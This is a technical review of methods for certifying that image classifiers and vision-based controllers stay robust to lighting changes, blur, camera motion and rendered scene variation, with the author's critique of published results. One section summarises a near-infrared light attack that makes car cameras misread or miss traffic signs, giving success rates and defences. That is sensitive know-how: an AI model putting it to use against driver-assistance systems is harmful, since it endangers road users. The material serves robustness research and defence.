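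Luo and colleagues write that the hull captures brightness and contrast changes perfectly, but this holds only while no pixel clips. For example, if two pixels have values 0.95 and 0.5, brightening by 0.05 gives 1.0 and 0.55. A hull built for brightness changes of up to 0.1 excludes this image, because it allows at most 0.975 at the brighter pixel when the darker one is 0.55. For the brightness range of 2/255 used in the experiment, the error is at most half a step on the 8-bit scale, but it grows with the range. A layer with an explicit clip avoids this error.

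### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called the kernel. For motion in a straight line, the weights lie along a short line segment, which *Estimation of non-uniform motion blur using a patch-based regression convolutional neural network* (2024) describes by its length and angle. The length can be calculated from the pinhole model. For example, if a car travelling at 50 km/h carries a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a sign 3 metres to the side smears over about 1 pixel at a distance of 20 metres and 4 pixels at 10 metres. Because nearby objects smear more than distant ones, no single kernel fits the whole image.

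One way to verify robustness to blur is to test every kernel. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this for square averaging kernels, whose width must be a whole number of pixels. An image 32 pixels wide allows only 31 widths, from 2 to 32. Running the network on each gives a complete proof for those kernels, but real optics also produce every strength of blur in between.

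At the other extreme, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's 2022 method covers every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. Each pixel can then take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood, independently of other pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the method certified between 0% and 30% of images on small networks, even for the smallest kernel, 3×3.

Brückner and Lomuscio instead choose one blur and vary its strength z from 0 to 1. For a diagonal smear three pixels long, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two neighbours on the diagonal get z/3 each. If the centre has the value 0.9 and the neighbours 0.3 and 0.6, the blurred value is

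(1 − 2z/3) · 0.9 + (z/3) · (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.9 − 0.3z

Every pixel is a linear function of z, so a single linear layer before the network encodes the blur exactly. The verifier then searches over only one input, z, and can divide its range into pieces. Brückner and Lomuscio report certifying most queries for small kernels and low strengths, and some for large kernels. The earlier method certified none on the same networks.

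Their set consists of mixtures of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, which raises the same question as fog. For a smear nine pixels long, z = 0.5 gives a sharp picture with a faint nine-pixel smear over it, whereas a car at half the speed produces a shorter smear with no sharp picture underneath. The method could cover these shorter smears too. A horizontal smear four pixels long, for example, is exactly a mixture of a three-pixel and a five-pixel smear, so verifying the step from each odd length to the next would include all the lengths between.

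If a manufacturer's blur model is more complicated, an approximation can replace it. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the sensor maker's blur function, which uses operations that current verifiers do not support, and placed this network before the wildfire detector. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with sensor noise. That is reasonable engineering, but a strict proof would need a bound on the error, which the specification could include as a small norm ball around the network's output image.

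For out-of-focus blur, Korzh and colleagues report a statistical certified accuracy of 59% on ImageNet for blur parameters from 1 to 4. Deliberate motion blur is a harsher test. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computes motion blur that misleads a network, reports high success rates, and argues that such blur could occur in reality. A certificate for motion blur in one direction would not cover blur kernels that an attacker can choose freely.

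### Real light and the gain-and-offset set

The table sets the effects of light and motion against a certificate for gain and offset over the whole image.

| Effect | Covered? | What the specification needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change of exposure | Yes, where the original is not overexposed | Wide enough ranges |
| Even white or grey fog | Yes | Wide enough ranges |
| Coloured light at sunset or under street lamps | No | A gain for each colour |
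| Cast shadow | No | A gain for each region and the position of the edge |
| Glare as an even veil | Yes | A large enough offset |
| Glare as spots or streaks | No | A region with free pixel values |
| Flicker | No | A gain that varies from row to row |
| Motion blur | No | A kernel |

The ranges matter as much as the form. Cameras usually store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light they receive, so a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 on pixel values corresponds to 0.6 to 1.5 times the light. Direct sun is several times brighter than open shade. Automatic exposure cancels much of this difference, but it responds to the whole scene, so with a low sun in view, the camera may darken a sign that was already in shadow.

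Overexposure causes a different problem, because the specification starts from a recorded image. If the sky has reached the maximum value of 1, a gain of 0.8 turns it an even grey. A real camera with a shorter exposure would record the clouds, but that image is not in the set.

Flicker comes from lamps that switch on and off faster than people can see. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the lamp leaves bright and dark bands. If their spacing is known, the formula for a pixel in row i is

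x′ = x · (1 + p sin ωi + q cos ωi)

where ω sets the spacing, and p and q together set the strength and position of the bands. This is linear in p and q, so a layer before the network can encode it. Lamps that switch abruptly would need extra terms.

### Attacks with infrared light

An attacker can use light as well as stickers. Earlier attacks used shadows, visible projections, lasers and flickering lamps, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026). The paper's attack shines patterned infrared light on a traffic sign. People cannot see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter can detect it. Zimmer and colleagues write that many car cameras omit the filter because it impairs vision at night.

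They tested ten patterns for each of five intended errors, using their own networks and a stationary camera a few metres from the sign. They then drove past the sign from 30 metres away. The stationary columns show the percentage of patterns that worked, and the driving columns show the percentage of frames.

| Intended error | Indoors | Outdoors | Driving at 10 km/h | Driving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
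| Lower speed limit | 100 | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Higher speed limit | 100 | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign becomes speed limit | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any other sign | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign not detected | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

Nine of the ten patterns tested also worked against a second camera with a different sensor. But the stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, which is about as bright as a heavily overcast day. In simulations with German signs, the success rate for the lower speed limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Full daylight is brighter than that, so the attack seems mainly a danger at dusk, at night and in dull weather. Cars that remember signs would also resist the hiding attack. If the attack works in 85.7% of frames, the formula from the tests on production cars gives it a 21% chance of hiding the sign every time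 in ten independent opportunities.

The effect on the pixels is not a plain change of brightness. In the model that Zimmer and colleagues fitted to their measurements, infrared light adds to each colour an amount proportional to the red value:

x′(colour) = x(colour) + ρ(colour) · x(red)

The factor ρ is largest for red and shrinks as daylight gets stronger. A layer with three parameters could encode this exactly if the infrared light were uniform over the whole sign. Such a layer would miss the attack, though, because the networks still classify the sign correctly under an infrared spot without a pattern. A specification that divides the sign into 256 squares, each lit or unlit, has to cover 2^256 patterns.

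Patch certificates don't help much either, since the pattern can extend over the entire sign. Zimmer and colleagues also tried defences without proofs. In simulation, two kinds of image smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 68% and 62%, and training on attacked images reduced it to 63%. Their own detector, which rejects signs that contain unusually many separate shapes, cut the rate to 2% for stationary photographs and 25% for images from the moving car, where distant signs are small and harder to divide into shapes. An infrared filter would block the light before it reaches the sensor, but the camera would work less well in the dark.

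## Camera movement in front of a flat sign or a runway

When a camera moves in front of a flat surface, the surface's image shifts, stretches or tapers. A formula called the homography gives the new position of every point exactly. In 2026, Durand and colleagues used it to extend deterministic verification from rotated pictures to moving cameras. They work for Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, and Safe Intelligence, which makes verification software for neural networks. Both companies would benefit if regulators accepted such proofs, but most of the results reflect poorly on the networks, and the code is public.

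### The homography

Suppose a camera photographs a flat surface, moves and photographs it again. Let P be the position of a point on the surface in the first camera's coordinates. Because the surface is flat, all of its points satisfy

nᵀP = −d

Here d is the distance from the camera to the surface, and n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface, pointing to the camera's side. The product nᵀP multiplies the matching coordinates of n and P and adds up the results. In the second camera's coordinates, the same point is at

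P′ = RP + t

where R is a 3×3 matrix that describes the camera's rotation, and t is the first camera's position as seen from the second. On the surface, −nᵀP/d equals 1, so multiplying t by it changes nothing:

P′ = RP − t(nᵀP)/d = (R − tnᵀ/d)P

The camera matrix K has the rows (f, 0, x_c), (0, f, y_c) and (0, 0, 1), where f is the focal length in pixels and (x_c, y_c) is the image centre. K converts a position in space into a pixel, and its inverse K⁻¹ converts a pixel into a direction. Going from the old pixel to a direction, through the movement and back to a pixel gives the homography:

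H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹

To apply H, one writes the old pixel as (u, v, 1), multiplies it by H, and divides the first two numbers of the result by the third to get the new pixel. The third number is the point's new depth divided by its old depth.

Suppose a sign faces the camera from 20 metres away, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves half a metre to the right. The depth doesn't change, so the third number is 1, and H shifts the whole sign 25 pixels to the left. If the camera turns to one side or moves towards a slanted surface, the third number varies across the image and the picture tapers.

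### A small yaw

Yaw turns the camera left or right without changing its position, so t = 0 and the formula reduces to H = KRK⁻¹. This no longer depends on the distance or slant of the surface, so it holds for any scene, flat or not.

The size of the effect follows from the angles. A pixel a places to the right of the centre looks in a direction at an angle β to the camera's axis, where tan β = a/f. After a yaw of ψ, the same pixel looks in a direction at an angle β + ψ to the old axis. The old image shows that direction at a distance from its centre of

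a₀ = f · tan(β + ψ)

For the central pixel, β is 0 and the distance is f · tan ψ. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of 1 degree moves the content at the centre by 17.5 pixels. The content that ends up 500 pixels to the right of the centre comes from 22.0 pixels further right.

Away from the middle row, the content also moves vertically. If the second pixel is 300 rows below the centre too, its content comes from 2.7 rows further down, while the content of the matching pixel on the left comes from 2.6 rows further up. One side of the picture therefore shrinks in height and the other grows, which no rotation, shift, scaling or shear of the image can reproduce.

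### Why division by depth causes trouble

Rotation, shift, scaling and shear are affine maps, so the formula for a pixel's source position never divides by anything that depends on the pixel. Over a limited range of the parameter, there is a maximum rate at which the source position can change with the parameter. The piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues relies on such a maximum to guarantee its bounds between the sampled angles.

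A homography divides by depth, which can be zero. In the yaw formula, this happens when β + ψ reaches 90 degrees. The pixel's ray is then perpendicular to the old axis, and its source position goes to infinity. No finite Lipschitz constant holds over a range of angles that includes this one.

Durand and colleagues solve the problem by computing this critical angle for every pixel and keeping it out of the range. The speed is then finite and reaches its maximum at one end of the range. At 500 pixels from the centre, the critical angle is 63 degrees. In their tests, the critical angles were all at least 72 degrees, far above any yaw they tried.

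For the pixel 500 places right of centre on the middle row, the source moves at 21.8 pixels per degree at first and 24.0 pixels per degree after a yaw of 5 degrees. If neighbouring pixels along its path differ by at most 0.05, the pixel's value can change by at most 24.0 × 0.05 = 1.2 per degree. Adding the slope of the trial bound, say 0.1, gives a valid Lipschitz constant of 1.3. The rest works as it does for rotation, except that the printed algorithm, unlike the older one, also adds the search tolerance to the largest violation found.

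The guarantee depends on these formulas being correct, and not all of them were at first. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected code that had left the slope of the trial bound out of the Lipschitz constant. A constant that is too small can make an unsound bound look sound. The paper still has an inconsistency for sideways movement above the ground. The matrix divides by the camera's height, but the formulas for the pixel's source and its speed divide one term by the focal length instead. The matrix is correct, so if the code uses the other version, the certificates for sideways movement may be invalid.

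### Results on standard networks

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They passed their bounds to VENUS, a verifier that can decide any query about such bounds given enough time. Each query covers either a turn of 0 to 5 degrees or a move of 0 to 1 metre. The table shows the percentage of images that were both classified correctly and certified.

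| Movement | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | Rotation | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | Vertical shift with tapering | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right) | Sideways shift with tapering | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | Stretch that increases towards the bottom | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | Shear | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Change of height | Vertical stretch | 53 | 24 | 0 |

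The last three rows treat each picture as if it lay on the ground in front of a level camera. That makes sense for road markings and runways, but not for road signs. An upright sign facing the car simply shifts when the car moves sideways and grows evenly when the car moves forward. The upper half of each picture is also above the horizon, where a level camera can't see the ground. So even a high score in the GTSRB column would have been little evidence about driving past a sign.

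Much of the difference between roll and yaw is probably due to how far the content moves, although the paper concludes that the networks have systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective. A smallest critical angle of 72 degrees implies a focal length of about 43 pixels for a 28-pixel digit. A yaw of 5 degrees then moves the content by 3.8 pixels at the centre and 4.3 pixels at the right edge. Most of this is a plain shift, and perspective adds only about half a pixel. A roll of 5 degrees moves the content at the edge by 1.2 pixels.

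The same calculation helps explain why the certified share falls as the range of yaws widens. On MNIST, the share was 76% for yaws of up to 1 degree, 57% for up to 3 degrees, 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10 degrees. A yaw of 10 degrees moves the digit by 7.6 pixels, over a quarter of the image's width. The margin around an MNIST digit is only about four pixels, so many digits are partly cut off at the edge.

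These angles do not carry over to a real car. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 30 pixels wide, a yaw of 0.23 degrees shifts the sign by the same fraction of its width as a 5-degree yaw does in the experiment. But software that finds and crops the sign would remove most of that shift.

### Uncertified images

Because VENUS checks an outer approximation, it may find a counterexample that no camera movement produces. The network may therefore still be right on an image that has no certificate.

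The verifier can also run out of time, as it did on 178 of the 600 GTSRB queries. For a wider CIFAR-10 network under yaw, it certified 6% of images and timed out on another 50%, so the network could actually be robust on more than half of them.

The search tolerance also enlarges the region. In the benchmark tests, the algorithm moved each bound outwards by the largest violation found plus a tolerance of 0.01, so each pixel can vary by about 0.01 in either direction even at an angle of 0. The region therefore contains roughly the whole L∞ ball of radius 2.5/255 around the original image. A network that fails anywhere in this ball can't get a certificate for even the smallest camera movement. Durand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the GTSRB network isn't robust even in small norm balls. That could account for all the zeros in its column, so the zeros are not good evidence of a weakness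 to camera movement.

Dividing the range into pieces would probably raise the other figures. Durand and colleagues mention this standard remedy but report no results with it. Cohen and colleagues found that it made a large difference for rotation.

The padding that fills the empty strip left by the movement matters less. For yaws of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the certified share was 34% with black padding and 42% with mirror padding, which reflects the neighbouring content. For yaws of up to 5 degrees, the shares were 7% and 9%. Mirror padding made no difference on GTSRB.

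Running time also limits the method. On a laptop, computing the bounds took an average of 42 seconds for MNIST and 1,859 seconds for CIFAR-10. For GTSRB, the bounds took 293 seconds and verification took another 5,324. On plain rotations of up to 5 degrees, which both methods can handle, Durand and colleagues' version took 99 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 910 for their copy of the older method.

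### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to detect whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing or go around. They took images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and reduced them to 32×32 pixels to make verification feasible. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covered less than one. They excluded the images in between, which are the most ambiguous.

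The network labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of the 187 visible runways. Training included randomly rotated, shifted and tapered images, but no method designed to make certification easier. The verifier was given only images that the network had labelled correctly, and it certified 16% of them for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

The 16% is surprisingly low for such a small movement. On a typical approach, an aircraft 1 kilometre from the runway is about 50 metres above the ground. If the 32-pixel image has a focal length of about 50 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the near end of the runway by 0.005 pixels. That changes pixel values there by at most 0.005, less than the search tolerance in the benchmark tests. If the runway test used real heights and the same tolerance, it mainly measured robustness in a small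 norm ball.

Durand and colleagues do not state the height assumed in their test. If it was about 1 metre, the movement was a tenth of the height, equivalent to moving 5 metres at a height of 50 metres. Either way, the result is weaker evidence of practical vulnerability than they suggest. They report no actual camera movement that changes the classifier's output, and running the network on a few hundred transformed copies of each image would be an easy way to look for one.

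The rotation result is easier to believe because, with the same focal length, a 1-degree yaw shifts the whole image by almost a pixel, and the runway may cover as few as 26 pixels in total.

### Statistical certificates for scenes with depth

A homography can't describe a sideways movement past a table with objects on it, because near and far points shift by different amounts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, represent such scenes as a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points with known positions in space. To produce the view from a new camera position, a program projects all the points into the image and keeps the nearest one at each pixel. This handles occlusion if the cloud also contains the hidden surfaces.

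The method is randomised smoothing over camera positions. The system renders many views from random positions and angles around the camera's own, classifies each view and returns the majority label. Every view comes directly from the point cloud, so two movements in succession give exactly the same image as one combined movement. This avoids the interpolation error that complicated smoothing over image rotations. For rotations about a fixed axis, the label cannot change as long as

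√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where θ is the camera's rotation, t_x, t_y and t_z are its sideways, vertical and forward movements, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding random movement. As before, p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. With 1,000 views and a 1% chance of error, a unanimous vote gives p₁ = 0.9954. If the random forward movements have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the certificate then covers 26 centimetres.

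Hu and colleagues tested this on 120 simulated views from their MetaRoom dataset, which has 20 household objects, each on a small table in an empty room. The results in the table below are for one network design, which the researchers trained separately for each kind of movement.

| Movement | Range | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward or back | ±10 cm | 81.7 |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8 |
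| Up or down | ±5 cm | 89.2 |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3 |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7 |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7 |

These figures are far better than those of Durand and colleagues, and the networks are much larger. But each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, which is ten times the rate that Li and colleagues allowed for image rotations. The test is also easier for the network because it shows one object at a time in an otherwise empty room.

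The need for a point cloud is a bigger problem in practice, because the system requires one every time it classifies an image, unless it physically moves the camera and takes more photographs. Hu and colleagues tried moving a camera with a robot arm, using ten real photographs for each vote. For small movements in six directions, accuracy rose by between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points, which is a small gain for a test with 114 camera positions. They issued no certificates in this experiment.

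*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that adds the random noise to the pixels instead. The system can then classify an image from the camera's picture alone, but a certificate still requires rendered views from a series of nearby positions. In a point-cloud image, each pixel keeps the colour of one point as the camera moves, until another point replaces it. If two neighbouring positions are close enough, every pixel in any view between them matches the same pixel in one of the two end images. If D is the L2 distance between the end images, the squared distances from the in-between view to each of them add up to D², so that view lies within D/√2 of the nearer one. If the smoothing radius at both ends is larger than D/√2, the certificate covers all the positions in between.

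This took about 3,500 rendered views for movements of up to 10 millimetres along the line of sight, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method. Certified accuracy was 22.3%, and it rose to 39.2% when a program removed the noise before classification. Smoothing over camera positions reached 49.1% in the same experiment. The abstract's figure of "approximately 80% certified accuracy" is the ratio of 39.2% to 49.1%.

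Another variant needs only the points visible from a single position, which a depth camera can supply. It assumes that newly visible surfaces are never in front of the surfaces already visible nearby. This assumption fails when a post hidden behind a sign comes into view in front of distant trees. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable outdoor data and did not validate the method in the real world.

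The same group's *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) presents a deterministic method. It argues that statistical guarantees are not enough for safety-critical uses, because some certificates will be false. The method renders views at closely spaced positions and computes linear bounds on every pixel value. Deterministic tools are tested on much smaller ranges of movement, as in the verification competition's MetaRoom benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as having convolutional networks with four and six layers and images of 32×56 pixels. Its example movements are only a ten-thousandth of the statistical ranges for forward movement and yaw.

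### What the flat-surface model leaves out on a real approach

Durand and colleagues avoid needing a point cloud by making four assumptions about the surface, the lens and the scene. The table lists some situations that each assumption excludes.

| Assumption | Approaching a road sign | Approaching a runway |
|---|---|---|
| The surface is flat | The pole and the background move differently from the sign | Runways can slope, and buildings and trees stand above the ground |
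| The lens is known | Heat or vibration changes the calibration | The cockpit window bends the light |
| Nothing blocks the view | A lorry or a branch covers part of the sign | Another aircraft is on the runway, or low cloud covers it |
| The light stays the same | Glare moves across the sign as the car moves | Guidance lights beside the runway look red or white depending on the angle |

The flatness assumption matters most when the image includes a lot of background. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, a sign at 20 metres shifts by 25 pixels, but trees at 60 metres shift by only 8. The homography for the sign moves the trees by 25 pixels too. A tight crop around the sign avoids most of this error, and pure rotations avoid it completely because they don't require a flat scene. An error in the lens calibration affects both cases. If the true focal length is 1% longer than specified,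 a point 500 pixels from the centre is 5 pixels from where the model puts it.

A specification could cover some of these effects with extra parameters, such as a range of focal lengths or a gain and offset for the light. The formula for H already allows all six kinds of camera movement at once, but the experiments vary only one at a time. A real vehicle rolls, pitches and moves forward simultaneously, but each extra parameter makes the bounds looser or requires many more pieces.

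The certified movements are also tiny compared with the length of an approach. A car at 50 km/h covers a metre in 0.07 seconds. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds, and it moves 2.3 metres between images if the camera takes 30 per second. The certificates therefore account for uncertainty about where the camera was when it took each image. Covering the last kilometre of an approach in steps of 10 centimetres would take 10,000 images, each with its own certificate.

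## Rendering a whole scene for a vision-based controller

On a street or an airfield, objects stand at many distances, so the homography for a flat surface does not apply. To bound the images from such a scene, a verifier needs a three-dimensional model and a way to render it from a range of camera poses at once. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splat scenes, models that software can learn from ordinary photographs. Its tool, AbstractSplat, computes lower and upper limits on each pixel's colour that hold for every pose in the range.

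### From splats to pixels

A splat is a soft blob with a position, a colour, an opacity between 0 and 1, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. It is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards like a normal distribution. Thousands of overlapping splats make up a wall or a tree.

To colour a pixel, the renderer converts each splat to camera coordinates and projects it onto the image, where it becomes a flat blob with centre m and a 2×2 covariance matrix M. The splat's effective opacity at pixel u is

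a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ M⁻¹ (u − m))

where o is its own opacity. The renderer then blends the splats:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [splat j is nearer than splat i])

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so each colour cᵢ fades according to the opacity of everything in front of it.

AbstractSplat carries linear lower and upper bounds through these steps. Suppose a round splat is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the camera moves up to 10 centimetres to the right. At the full 10 centimetres, the splat's centre has moved from 100 to 90 pixels right of the image centre. If the splat's opacity is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 5 pixels, its effective opacity at the pixel where its centre started falls from 0.8 to 0.11. The formulas for projection and opacity are curved but continuous, so the tool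 can enclose them between straight lines.

Inverting M is harder, because it involves a division by a number that is close to zero for long, thin splats. In one example from the paper, an entry of M varies by about 1%, from 0.3158 to 0.3196, and the bounds on the matching entry of the inverse run from 37.9 to 51.9. AbstractSplat therefore replaces the division with a series. If X₀ is the inverse of the matrix in the middle of the range, I is the identity matrix and D = I − MX₀, then

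M⁻¹ = X₀(I + D + D² + D³ + …)

The tool stops after a chosen power of D, normally the eighth, and adds a bound on the remaining terms. For a single number between 0.8 and 1.2, D is at most 0.2 in size, and the remaining terms total less than a millionth. The series only works if D is small, so the tool divides the pose range until D is small enough. On a test matrix, the gap between the upper and lower bounds fell from 1.22 with the usual formula to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that sampling found. Retraining a scene with a penalty on thin splats also tightened the bounds considerably.

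A renderer normally sorts the splats by depth, from front to back, but the order can change over a range of poses. Suppose a red and a green splat, each with an effective opacity of 0.8, might swap places. Bounds based on sorting allow the red splat to be in both places at once, which gives a red value of up to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The blending formula above compares splats in pairs and counts each one once, so it gives the correct upper limit of 0.8. In a test with three splats, the upper limit on red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 without it, and sampling found a maximum of 0.574.

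### Scene sizes, pose ranges and running times

The table shows some of the experiments. The gap is the distance between the highest and lowest colours the bounds allow for a pixel, averaged over the image. It is 0 if the bounds fix every pixel's colour and 1.73 if they allow any colour at every pixel. The last column gives the gap between the extremes that random sampling found. Distances are in each scene's own units (0.1 is 10 centimetres in the bulldozer scene).

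| Scene | Splats | Largest change of pose | Pieces | Image | Time | Gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 in each direction | 20 | 80×80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.3 radians (17°) of yaw | 60 | 80×80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 along one axis | 200 | 72×72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 along one axis | 1 | 100×100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
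| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 in each direction | 1 | 200×200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 in each direction | 1 | 160×160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The scenes are large, but the bounds are loose. The tree stump has the smallest gap, 0.12. If that gap is spread evenly over the three colours, each value can vary by about 0.035 either way, slightly more than the 8/255 ball allows. For the garden, the bounds cover nearly two thirds of the full range. Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the blending formula.

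The only earlier tool of this kind, published by Habeeb and colleagues in 2024, works on scenes made of triangles and handles changes of position but not rotation. The abstract of *Abstract Rendering* reports a speed-up of 2 to 14 times over this tool "while preserving precision", but the published running times give ratios from 1.3 to about 17. AbstractSplat usually has tighter bounds than the earlier tool on the worst pixel, but for the larger movements its average gap is two to five times as wide. Dividing the range into smaller parts would tighten the bounds but use up some of the time saved.

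Li and colleagues did not connect the bounds to a neural network. If they passed on only each pixel's lower and upper bounds, the verifier would again have a box, in which every pixel can vary independently. They suggest tracking the dependence between pixels as future work.

### From one image to a path of states

A controller's errors affect what it sees next. If a network steers slightly wrong, the next image comes from a slightly different place. With a state s (such as position and speed), a camera P, a controller C and equations of motion f, the loop is

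s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

A verifier starts from a set of states, bounds the images the controller could receive, uses the image bounds to bound the controller's actions, and uses the action bounds to bound the next states. Repeating this gives an outer approximation of the reachable set, which is all the states the system could be in after a given number of steps. If the approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

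Loose image bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single classification, because they also widen the set of possible next images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark in which a car brakes behind a stopped one. In each step of 0.1 seconds, the speed v falls by 0.1(ku + a₀), where u is the brake command between 0 and 1. For example, with k = 9, a₀ = 0.4 and a speed of exactly 6 m/s, the next speed is between 5.33 and 5.51 m/s if the verifier bounds the command between 0.5 and 0.7. If it can only bound the command between 0.2 and 1, the next speed is between 5.06 and 5.78 m/s, a range four times as wide, and the next set of images is larger too.

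In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett cut the scene into separate pictures instead of using a full three-dimensional renderer. Each picture has a mask that marks its pixels, and they work out how each picture moves when the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the upper link's picture rotates by the first joint angle. The lower link's picture rotates by the second angle and shifts to the end of the upper link. DeepG, the method from the section on rotation, bounds each moving picture and its mask. A bound-propagation tool then combines the layers, passes the result through the controller, and applies the equations of motion.

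Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, with controllers that receive colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The resulting sets contained all the sampled states and stayed informative for several steps, but they widened as the steps accumulated, most of all for Acrobot's lower link. The researchers write that no earlier method could produce such sets for the cart or Acrobot for even one step. They did not check the sets against a safety requirement. The scenes also have few parts and plain backgrounds, and it would be much harder to cut a street into flat pictures whose movement depends on the state in a known way.

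### Learned substitutes for the camera

When nobody can write down how a state determines an image, a second neural network can learn it from examples. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The controller estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ. The researchers trained the second network, called a generator, on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator. It turns p, θ and two random numbers, called latent variables, into a picture of the runway. The latent variables account for differences between images that p and θ don't determine, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

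Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, and existing tools can verify this network. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. The proof required major simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200×360 pixels to 8×16 in greyscale and replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it.

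As with any outer approximation, generated images that the camera never produces only make the proof harder. But the proof doesn't cover images that the camera can produce and the generator cannot. To look for such images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image and measured the distance. This check is sensible, but the training images also came from the simulator rather than a real camera.

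To address the unnecessary images, Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables, so that each state gives exactly one 96×96-pixel image. They also trained their generator, which they call a deterministic world model, to produce images on which the controller acts as it would on the originals. The table compares it with a generator that has latent variables. The image error is the mean squared difference from the simulator's image. The path error is the average deviation from the path that the simulator's images would produce, as a percentage of the state range. The last two columns give the width of the verifier's bounds on the margin by which the system meets its requirement.

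| Benchmark | Image error, latent | Image error, deterministic | Path error, latent | Path error, deterministic | Bound width, latent | Bound width, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.0273 | 0.0019 | 5.49 | 0.80 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Car on a hill | 0.0480 | 0.0029 | 3.52 | 0.07 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.0076 | 0.0008 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car | 0.0254 | 0.0080 | 5.26 | 4.45 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

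Geng and colleagues used these tighter bounds and a method for dividing the starting states to check whether the requirement holds. They could decide this for 99% of the starting range for the car on a hill, 96% for the pendulum and 92% for the cart, but only 44% for the braking car. On average, 67 to 78% of the remaining looseness came from the images rather than the equations of motion.

The deterministic model suits these benchmarks because their simulated scenes depend almost entirely on the state. On a real runway, the same position looks different at noon, at dusk and after rain. A model that gives one image per position leaves out the others, and its bounds are tight partly for that reason. Adding measured quantities such as the sun's angle to the state would capture some of this variation, and the limits on these quantities would have a physical meaning, unlike limits on latent variables.

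### The gap between the renderer and the camera

All of these proofs apply only to rendered images. AbstractSplat's soundness theorem guarantees that its bounds contain every image the ordinary splat renderer would produce from the same scene. A camera in the real garden may record an image the renderer would not produce, because leaves have grown or the splats never matched the garden exactly. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of such scene models an open question.

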